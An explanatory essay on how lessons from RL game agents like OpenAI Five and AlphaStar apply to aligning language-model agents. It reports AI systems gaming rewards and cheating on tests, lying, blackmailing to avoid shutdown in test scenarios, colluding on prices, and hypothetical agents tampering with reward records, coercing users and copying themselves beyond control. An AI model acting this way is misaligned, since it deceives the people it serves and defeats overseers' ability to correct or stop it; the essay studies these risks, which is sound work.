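# Deep reinforcement-learning game agents and the alignment of language models: which lessons carry over

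## How game agents and language-model agents are trained

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts, a program scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Between 2017 and 2021, the best-known such systems played video games. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their builders and users intend, took many of their examples from these game-playing agents and from smaller experiments in which several agents learned together in a simulated world.

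The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models. A language model learns to predict human text before it goes through reinforcement learning, so it can already write and program by then. Researchers disagree about how many lessons from game agents still apply, and much of the disagreement depends on details of training. Here, a *game agent* is a neural network that learned by reinforcement learning to play a game or act in a simulated world, usually with little or no language. A *language-model agent* is a language model that works through many steps to complete a task, using tools or talking to others.

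### Policies, rewards and the policy gradient

At each step, an agent receives an observation and picks an action according to its *policy*, a function that assigns a probability to every available action in every situation. For a neural network with weights $\theta$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The environment returns a number called the *reward*, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) searches for weights that maximize the average total reward.

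OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and most language models that go through RL all use some version of the same update, the *policy gradient*. After the agent has taken action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and the consequences are in, the training program changes the weights like this:

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(G_t - V(s_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $G_t$ is the reward the agent collected from step $t$ onward, $V(s_t)$ is a prediction of that reward, and $\alpha$ scales the update. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make $a_t$ more probable. The term in brackets, called the *advantage*, determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. Suppose a win gives a reward of 1, a loss gives 0, and the prediction at some moment is 0.7. If the agent goes on to win, the advantage is 0.3, and the update makes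 its action somewhat more likely. If it loses, the advantage is −0.7, and the update makes the action less likely, by a larger adjustment.

The formula gives some credit to every action in a won game, including blunders, because it doesn't identify which action won the game. Only averaging over a very large number of games separates the good moves from the bad. To help, trainers often discount distant rewards, so that an action gets credit mainly for what happens soon after it.

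In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents learn in the same environment. Each agent's environment includes the others, so it changes as they learn, and a policy that used to win may start to lose. In *self-play*, the simplest version, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Dota 2 and StarCraft II are *zero-sum* between the two sides, since one side's gain is the other's loss. In a *general-sum* game, both sides can gain or both can lose. A *social dilemma* is a general-sum game in which each agent does better by acting selfishly, but all end up worse off if they all do so.

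### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete to destroy the main structure in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Games last about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five, the system described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), acted on every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 times a game. By comparison, the paper puts a chess game at 80 moves and a Go game at 150. At each decision, the system read about 16,000 values and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. A separate copy of the same network, with about 159 million weights, controlled each hero. The copies had no explicit communication channel between them (OpenAI, 2018).

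The team simplified the game for OpenAI Five. They limited both sides to 17 of the 117 heroes, banned a few items that let a player control several units, and used hand-written scripts to buy items and handle some other tasks.

Training began from random weights. OpenAI said the system used no human replays to get started, and in its first games the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. Berner and colleagues report in a footnote that they used human play in only one place. When they randomised the items each hero would buy, to add variety, they drew the substitutes from what people usually buy for that hero.

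A single win or loss after 20,000 steps gives an agent little to learn from, so the researchers used a *shaped* reward, with points for things that human players generally agree are good. A hero earned 0.006 for each unit of gold and lost 1 for dying. A win earned every hero on the team 5, and destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6 before any reduction for time. All rewards except the one for winning shrank during the game, to 0.6 of their value every ten minutes, so after half an hour the barracks was worth about 1.3 and the win still 5. The researchers subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's, which kept the rewards zero-sum, and blended each hero's own reward with its team's average. They chose these numbers at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes afterwards.

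In a smaller experiment, the team turned off reward shaping and rewarded only the final result. The agent learned far more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155. On that scale, random play scores 0, a hand-written bot about 105, and the version that beat the world champions 254.

The agent trained through self-play. It played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and the other 20 per cent against older versions, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies the latest version had stopped using.

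The main run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. During that time the game's publisher kept changing Dota 2 and OpenAI's engineers kept changing the network. More than twenty times, the engineers transferred the old weights into a new version and continued training, a procedure they called surgery. By the match against the champions, computing the weight updates had taken about 770 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 6.7 × 10²² arithmetic operations. That figure excludes the machines that played the games, and the team estimated that the updates made up only about 30 per cent of the total cost.

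In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the yearly world championship. On April 13, 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The team then opened it to the public for four days, partly to see whether inventive players could find a reliable way to beat it. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, and 29 teams beat it at least once. The win rate slightly overstates its strength, because 3,140 of the wins were games that the human side abandoned. The team also trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game and code. This took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for the original, and the second agent won over 98 per cent of its games against the original.

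An agent of this kind does not output explanations of its actions, and Berner and colleagues write that its intentions are often hard to infer. For example, a hero near a tower may be carrying out a plan to destroy it, or may just be dealing whatever damage it can. To investigate, they trained small additional networks to predict outcomes from the agent's internal state, such as whether a given hero would soon help destroy a given building. In the first game against OG, the prediction for two heroes rose as they attacked a tower, then fell back to zero when human players chased them away. This suggests a plan, but the method covers only the few outcomes the researchers chose to predict.

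### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game, usually played one against one in competition. Each player picks one of three races, gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and loses when they have no buildings left. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game next. There are about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019).

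Numbers like that make it unattractive to start from random weights, and the paper gives a good example. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units would eventually do better by building aircraft. But aircraft only help after a long and exact sequence of steps, and the agent's clumsy first attempts lose more games than its ground army does. An agent learning by trial and error will therefore turn away from aircraft before it learns to use them.

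DeepMind first trained the agent to imitate people. The team trained a network on 971,000 recorded games from the top 22 per cent of players to predict each human action from the situation before it. They also gave the network a short summary of the player's strategy, including the first twenty units and buildings, so that it would learn many styles of play instead of averaging them. They then refined it on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. The resulting agent ranked above 84 per cent of human players before it had received any reward for winning.

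The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and no discounting. Agents could also earn *pseudo-rewards* for following a strategy drawn at random from the human games. Throughout this stage, the agent was penalized whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation-trained network. The update was a policy gradient of the form above. One version included an extra factor, $\min(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\theta'},\, 1)$, to correct for the use of games played by an older copy of the policy, $\pi_{\theta'}$. Opponents came from a *league*, a varied population that included agents trained only to find the main agents' weaknesses. Twelve agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips.

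The team measured the value of the human data by adding it back piece by piece in a reduced set-up, with one map and one match-up of races. With no human data, the agent reached a rating of 149, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in elite bot scores 603. Imitation alone gave 936. Reinforcement learning from that starting point, without the penalty, gave 1,020, a surprisingly small gain. Adding the penalty raised the rating to 1,400, and adding the human strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. In this experiment, then, the agent did better when training kept it close to human play than when it only started from human play.

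For the final test, AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the official online service, against opponents who did not know what they were facing. It had a restricted camera view and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, limits that a professional player had approved. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues point out that such games estimate ordinary playing strength and do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly to find a weakness.

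### From text predictor to agent

A language model handles text as a string of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. In *pretraining*, it learns only to predict the next token, using an enormous amount of text. The AI company Anthropic, for instance, trained its model Fable 5 on a mix of public internet data, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text rather than answering questions, as the handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses. A base model given a question may well produce more questions.

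The first step towards an assistant is again imitation. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. By this point it has a strong *prior*, which is the behaviour a system has learned from human data before reinforcement learning starts.

*Preference training* comes next. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. In the original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict those judgements, and its score is then used as the reward. A later, simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on the comparisons, without the second network. The timeline in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes DPO as the step that made alignment training accessible to many more developers.

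From about 2024 developers added a further stage, *RL with verifiable rewards*, in which a program scores the model's answers. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs the tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way at large scale, and R1 came to write long chains of reasoning in which it reflected on its work and checked it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes this development to RL on verifiable rewards. For the many useful tasks that have no answer key, developers have turned to *rubrics*, which are lists of explicit criteria. Another language model scores the answer on each criterion and combines the scores into a single number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes training depend heavily on the quality of the judge model.

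Language-model post-training is a simpler reinforcement-learning problem than Dota. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the situation as the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action as the next token. Each action only adds that token to the text. The reward normally arrives once, at the end, so the whole response can be treated as a single action. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses this simplification. It has the model answer the same problem several times and, in effect, uses the group's average score as the prediction $V$ in the policy gradient. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, and (leaving aside a rescaling step) the correct attempts get an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25.

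Training becomes more like a game again when the model can use tools, because the results of searching the web, running a program or editing a file depend on the world outside the model. *MLExpert* (2026) lists several systems that train this way. SWE-Gym collects attempts at programming tasks in environments that execute the code, while Search-R1 and WebRL learn to use tools over many turns from the environment's responses and the final outcome. Clay and colleagues estimate that a conversation of many turns could easily involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the famous systems that play Go and StarCraft. Their comparison leaves out OpenAI Five, whose sequences of 20,000 steps are comparable in length to such a conversation.

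Language-model agents are trained alongside other agents less often than game agents are. The standard set-up trains one policy on one task. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found one clear public exception among deployed systems. Moonshot used RL to train its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 sub-agents, and its successor K2.6 directs up to 300. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but the companies do not disclose in their public documentation whether they used RL to train the coordination. The teams are also growing. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2*, its announcement of a newer model, that the model can run engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, sometimes more than a thousand.

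### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Reinforcement learning on its own would change a language model in any way that raised the score. Developers therefore often add a charge for moving away from a fixed *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. In the form that appears in *DéjàQ* (2026), among many other papers, training maximises

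$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[\,r(x,y)\,\bigr] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response and $r$ the reward. The second term contains the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

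The penalty is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour responses that the reference model would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Clay and colleagues cite 2017 work by their co-author Natasha Jaques for the idea. They say the penalty keeps the model's language fluent and guards against *reward hacking*, which is earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

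A little algebra gives the policy that maximises this objective exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted by reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model answers some problem correctly once in a thousand tries. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy is correct only about 0.27 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is correct about 96 per cent of the time. An answer to which the reference model gives a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the reward, although only experiments can show how much the reference model limits training in practice. Not everyone uses the penalty. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), for example, writes the objective for verifiable rewards as expected reward alone, which is the case $\beta = 0$.

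AlphaStar's loss function already included a term of this kind, the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that had learned from human replays, alongside terms for winning and for following human strategies. DeepMind applied the penalty to each action, while the formula above applies it to a whole response. This is mostly a difference in how the penalty is added up, since the divergence over a response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. A more substantial difference is that AlphaStar's reference policy had learned from people playing the same game the agent then trained on, while a language model's learns from human writing in general.

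OpenAI Five had no human policy to stay near. Its training did include a bonus for *entropy*, which rewarded varied choices. Up to a constant, this bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy picks every action with equal probability, so it pulled the agent towards random play. The team weakened it as training went on. OpenAI Five's learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also discouraged large changes in any single update. But PPO measures those changes from the agent's own most recent policy, which changes during training, so it slows the agent's movement without keeping it near any fixed policy.

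| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | Language-model agent, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | Random weights | Imitation of 971,000 human games | Pretraining on human text, then imitation of good responses |
| **Source of reward** | Winning, plus hand-chosen points for gold, survival, buildings and so on | Winning, plus pseudo-rewards for following human strategies | Predicted human preferences, checks by a program, rubrics that another model scores |
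| **Other agents in training** | Current and past copies of itself, as opponents and teammates | A league of past, current and specialist opponents | Often none; Moonshot trained Kimi to direct sub-agents, and other companies do not disclose |
| **Action space** | 8,000 to 80,000 actions per step | About 10²⁶ choices per step | One token per step from a fixed vocabulary; tokens add up to text, code and tool calls |
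| **Readability of reasoning** | No words; small added networks predicted a few outcomes from its internal state | No words; observers had its recorded games | Often a written chain of reasoning, which need not reflect everything that drove the answer |

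## The case that pretraining on human text makes the old lessons obsolete

In the late 2010s, many AI researchers thought general-purpose AI would come from training agents from random weights in games and simulated worlds. Such a system would be good at winning but know almost nothing about people, and its builders would have to find a way to give it human values. In 2022, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, cited the shift to language models as a reason for optimism. Leike said in a later interview that language models already know a great deal about people, can explain what a given moral philosophy recommends, and need fairly little further data to change how they behave.

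People who think the older lessons have lapsed make several separate arguments, and one can fail without the others.

### Games as a detour

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that reinforcement learning on games "was all a bit of a misstep", one that the early OpenAI shared. His own project there, an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, came far too early. An agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Karpathy said "you have to get the language model first", and companies that now train agents for the same job start from one.

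This holds up well as a claim about the order of work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that RL often produces strong gains in a language model in as few as ten steps. OpenAI Five would still have been wandering around the map after ten steps. The gains in language models come from slight variants of the policy gradient, without most of the search procedures, stored memories and learned simulators that RL researchers developed over the previous decade.

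Karpathy's complaint that games did not lead to useful agents doesn't show that the safety lessons were a detour too, because whether RL produces bad behaviour is a separate question. In the same interview, he called reinforcement learning "terrible" for its crude way of assigning credit. He also described a training run in which a language model's mathematics scores suddenly became perfect. Its answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", but the language model grading them gave them full marks.

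The detour argument would make the old lessons obsolete only if developers had stopped at pretraining and a little preference training. That was still roughly true in August 2024, when Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly shown true large-scale RL on a language model in an open domain, since tasks like summarising an article or telling a joke have no equivalent of winning. His remark was out of date within months. Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, names OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 as early models that went through heavy RL.

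### A prior made of people

A better argument for setting the game agents aside is that people can partly predict how language models behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the most developed version. To predict text that people wrote, a network has to model the people who wrote it and the characters they wrote about, so pretraining produces a network that can simulate a great many of them. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. A developer can therefore guess what a given kind of training will do by asking what sort of person would give the response it rewards.

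This explains some otherwise puzzling results. When researchers trained a language model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, it began to express a desire to harm people, which the code never mentioned. On the persona view, someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, and the training made the Assistant more like such a person. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, training on the same code did not produce the broader malice. Marks and colleagues also cite work on OpenAI's GPT-4o that found an internal feature controlling much of this behaviour. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters.

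Game agents that start from random weights have no human characters to draw on, so their goal-directed behaviour cannot have come from one. Marks and colleagues give the example of networks that reached superhuman play at chess and Go without human demonstrations. In language models, however, they expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which people know how to look for.

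Pretraining on human text does not make a language model safe. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. But a competition lawyer would recognise that behaviour at once, whereas nobody would have recognised OpenAI Five's stranger manoeuvres that way.

The argument holds only if post-training keeps reusing what pretraining built. Marks and colleagues think it mostly does, partly because training can adapt an existing character more easily than it can build separate goal-directed machinery. But they also say that far more post-training would give such machinery more opportunities to develop. Their intuition is that the persona view predicted behaviour no worse in 2025 than before, even though post-training grew substantially that year. One objection is that RL built goal-directed behaviour from scratch in Go, and enough RL might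 do the same inside a language model, alongside the human characters.

### The same recipe in a video game

If a human prior makes the difference, it should also help a game agent, even one with no language. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, applying the standard training sequence for language models to an agent in *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game for the Xbox.

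The researchers first trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded human play. At the start of a match, players run for about ten seconds to one of three jump pads, and the researchers wanted an agent that always chose a particular pad. An agent acting at random never reached any of them. The imitation agent reached a pad 56 per cent of the time, rising to 89 per cent after fine-tuning on 300 good runs. The researchers then trained a reward model on comparisons between runs and used RL to steer the agent towards the pad they preferred. A reward model built on the agent's own network needed about 100 comparisons to predict preferences with over 90 per cent accuracy. The human data therefore made the goal easier to specify as well as to reach.

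Jelley and colleagues had little trouble training the agent to reach the left pad. With the right pad, it still succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time after a day of training. The fine-tuned agent hardly ever ran to the right pad from the starting points on the right-hand side, so in half of its games RL had almost no successes to reinforce. The formula for the KL penalty describes this limit, in which training reweights things the starting policy already does. The researchers got past it with another round of imitation, using the 20 per cent of runs that the reward model scored highest.

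The result suggests that the dividing line between old and new systems may be whether an agent starts from human behaviour or from scratch, rather than whether it works with games or text. This would group AlphaStar with language models and separate them from OpenAI Five.

The experiment can't show whether a human prior survives heavy RL. The researchers changed only the last layer of the network during RL, so the agent could hardly have drifted far from human play. They suspect that this restriction is why they needed no KL penalty. They also used a program instead of people to supply the preferences.

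### Goals written in English

In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the more ambitious claim that the rise of *language agents* should cut estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe by about a factor of ten. They define a language agent as a language model inside an ordinary program that keeps the agent's goals, beliefs and plans in text files. The program prompts the model to summarise recent events or plan the next action from those beliefs and goals, then saves the output to the files. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town whose residents were all language agents. One resident started the day intending to run in a local election and spent it canvassing the neighbours.

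They start from the premise that the danger of losing control of an AI system depends on how hard the system is to align, and then address the main difficulties one at a time.

Writing down the right reward is difficult. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent gets the instruction in English, and its language model can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it. An agent may also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. One agent that learned to open chests in a world with few keys went on gathering keys in a world that had plenty. A language agent told to open chests can work out that spare keys are useless. People can also read a language agent's plans, or have a second model check them, before it acts.

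The last premise is that companies will build agents like this, because the agents are capable and easy to instruct and customers prefer systems they can understand.

To quantify the argument, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from a 2021 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The estimate is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events and on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

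| Proposition | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is much harder to build AGI that is unlikely to seek power than AGI that performs similarly without that safeguard | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
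| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Overall risk** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

The sizes of these reductions are illustrative. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judged that language agents make two of the propositions "very substantially" less likely, then interpreted that phrase first as a factor of ten and then as a factor of two. They offer no measurements that favour either factor, and the resulting estimates differ almost fortyfold.

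The weak point is the assumption that the language model inside the agent won't slip goals of its own into the plans it writes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought it unlikely to do so, because nobody tells the model that its answers are driving an agent. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long scheme only by leaving notes in the memory files, where people could read them. A commenter objected that developers would train models specifically to act as agents, which would in effect tell the models how they were being used. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that they did not count a model trained for agency and left to run as a language agent, and that they needed only to show that some designs are safer.

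That answer works for the definition but not for the risk estimates, which depend on what companies build. The commenter turned out to be right about what they would build. Developers now use RL to train models on long tasks with tools. The user still states the goal in English, but a reward function has shaped the model that reads it. The difficulty of specifying rewards now arises during training rather than in each individual task.

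The ability to read an agent's plans has held up better, as long as the text reflects what actually drives the agent. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 justified their answers without mentioning the hint in the prompt that had influenced those answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of this result and tried similar prompts on GPT-4. They did not see the effect, which is reassuring, but they tested only one model under one kind of pressure.

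### How far the optimiser can roam

Another argument is that language models do go through RL, but that this tells us little about whether the old lessons apply. In May 2024, Leong posted the question *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* on the forum LessWrong. A user called porby replied that "RL" is too broad a label to be a useful warning, because a developer could in principle use RL to make exactly the same changes to a network as supervised learning would. Porby argued that what matters is how much room the optimiser (the procedure that searches for good weights) has to find solutions its designers did not intend.

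If a simulated two-legged robot is trained to climb a mountain 15 kilometres away and is rewarded only at the summit, any way of getting there will do, including exploiting a fault in the physics simulation that flings it across the map. If the designers instead score every placement of every toe, the robot will probably walk much as they imagined. The summit-only reward leaves far more room for bad surprises, but it is also nearly impossible to train with, because a robot that moves at random never reaches the summit. On this view, when RL works in practice, it is because something has narrowed the search, such as a shaped reward or a good model of the world. The frightening case would be an impossibly fast computer that tried every possible policy and kept the one with the highest score.

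A version of OpenAI Five learned from wins and losses alone, without pretraining, but self-play helped narrow its search. An agent that plays against its equals wins about half the time, so it never has to wait long for a reward.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pressed porby on MuZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself board games and Atari games by learning its own model of each one. porby agreed that MuZero is RL and that it can discover play beyond human ability. But its search stays inside the game, and porby saw no risk of it becoming a general superintelligence with strong preferences about paperclips. porby thought preference training constrains a language model even more, because it mostly adjusts when the model uses abilities it already has.

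Byrnes answered that nobody can predict MuZero's strategies from its code, and that an optimiser with enough guidance to succeed can still have enough freedom to surprise its makers. porby didn't dispute this, and conceded that improved systems of MuZero's kind, working in more general environments, would be less constrained than preference training. The two therefore largely agree on the principle, and the argument is reassuring only if developers keep the search narrow.

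Pretraining on human text might make the old lessons obsolete partly because RL gives a network so little information by comparison. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that RL provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining. That would make it hard for RL to turn a model trained on human text into one that thinks in an alien way. But RL could still select bad behaviours the model already has, because choosing between existing behaviours takes very little information.

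*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a 2024 forum post, called it implausible that larger networks, pretraining and light preference training would yield a *schemer*, an AI that feigns good behaviour to pursue its own aims. The claim explicitly excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. A commenter asked about that case, in which developers train a capable model on outcomes for a very long time, until it learns to pursue goals of all kinds. Much of the field has since moved toward this kind of training.

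The first results alarmed Leike enough that he wrote an internal memo at Anthropic in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, o3 often lied, and most of the early models with heavy RL would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Later that year, newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did better on the automated audits that Anthropic uses as a partial measure of alignment. In these audits, one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another, and a third grades the transcript. Some targeted training data was enough to reduce blackmail and similar behaviour in Anthropic's models to roughly zero, starting with Sonnet 4.5.

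This is the best evidence for the optimists, because it comes from models trained well beyond light RL. But it relies on a measure that Leike calls very imperfect. Leike also describes the current work as alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce, and much of the method depends on that.

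## The case that the lessons return as reinforcement learning grows

People can read what language models write, and can often recognise how they fail, because the models learned from people. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from about three months after OpenAI described its o1 model, raised the concern that these advantages would be lost. Its author had hoped that AI companies would keep training models to predict text, and didn't mind preference training as long as it left a model's abilities roughly unchanged. But o1 suggested that companies would use reinforcement learning to increase those abilities.

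Two arguments lead from there back to the older research, and people often conflate them. The first is that the more of an agent's behaviour comes from pursuing a score, the more it should resemble the game agents. The second is that when many agents share an environment, they can obstruct, fight or conspire with each other however their developers trained them. Evidence for one argument gives little support to the other, because a lone agent can exploit its reward, and agents that never cheat can still start a price war.

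### Why trial and error is hard to predict

Steven Byrnes, who argued with porby about MuZero, defines reinforcement learning loosely: some of the system's outputs are better than others; nobody knows, even afterwards, exactly what the right output would have been; and the system therefore has to explore, trying things and then using whatever worked.

Winning a video game fits this definition, as do proving theorems, designing chips and founding companies. Training an image classifier doesn't, because every picture comes with its correct label. Pretraining doesn't either, because the correct next token is already in the text.

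The lack of an answer key also explains why Byrnes found MuZero's strategies unpredictable. A developer can guess that a base model will continue a web page roughly as web pages usually continue, but has no similar basis for predicting how a system will play when it has found its own way to win. Byrnes says the same of AlphaStar, but that overstates the case a little because AlphaStar's training tied it closely to human play.

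Byrnes claimed that AI built on RL would need its own safety methods, and that a massive increase in the RL applied to language models would bring new problems for those models too, but not that RL-based AI must end in disaster. This position is compatible with porby's view that the danger depends on how tightly the optimiser is constrained.

### The era of experience

The best-known forecast of a return to RL is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver worked at DeepMind on AlphaGo and on AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, and Sutton helped found the field of RL. They predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience".

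Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into periods. In the era of simulation, RL mastered closed problems with an exact reward, such as Go and StarCraft, but that success never carried over to the open-ended problems of the real world. The era of human data produced language models, which can do many things, but in exchange the field gave up agents' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They think the supply of human data that can still improve a strong model is running out, and that human data doesn't contain new theorems and technologies anyway. Their example of what comes next is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

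They expect agents to change in four ways:

- An agent will learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- It will act through computers, instruments and robots as well as through dialogue.
- Its reward will come from measured consequences. At present, an expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it. Silver and Sutton would have somebody eat the cake and report how it tasted.
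- It will plan with a learned model of the world, and may reason in ways that don't resemble human language.

These changes would remove short tasks, which give people frequent chances to step in, and reasoning in English, which lets people check a plan. Much of the optimists' case relies on these two things. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that long-running autonomous agents give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret.

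They also propose a way to steer such agents. A single measurement, such as profit or heart rate, would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so a neural network would combine many measurements into a reward that suits the user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the network. One way to write this two-level scheme is

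$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[\,u\,] \qquad \text{where} \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t r_\phi(s_t)\Bigr]$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward that the network computes from the measurements, $\pi_\phi$ is the policy that maximizes that reward, and $u$ is the satisfaction the user reports. The agent does most of its learning on the inner problem, where data is plentiful, and the outer problem needs only a little human feedback.

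Silver and Sutton argue that this makes mistakes correctable. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the outer level would change its reward long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise targets when they see others gaming them, but say it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They also expect the real world to slow AI down, since even an AI-designed drug has to go through trials.

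### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts the forecast but rejects the plan for steering the agents.

The problem starts with the reward. In the formula above, $u$ is only ever a recorded signal, and an agent that is good enough at influencing the world can influence the record. If the reward depends on steps counted by a wearable tracker, the agent can score well by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise without end and stop anyone from switching the agent off. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help, because the agent can coerce or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction.

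Even a good reward might not produce the intended goal. An agent that plans ahead hasn't yet received the reward for its plans, so it judges them with a learned prediction of reward, like the $V$ in the policy gradient. That prediction is reliable only for situations similar to past ones, and an inventive agent will think of new ones. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because they have learned to judge it as something to avoid, even though taking it would be rewarding. Some people with alcoholism go further and take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward. These decisions are good for the people who make them, but an agent that edits its reward to suit its present goals is a serious problem for its programmer. Training would normally correct a bad prediction after the agent had acted on it, but that's too late if the action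 was to copy itself to a computer outside the programmer's control.

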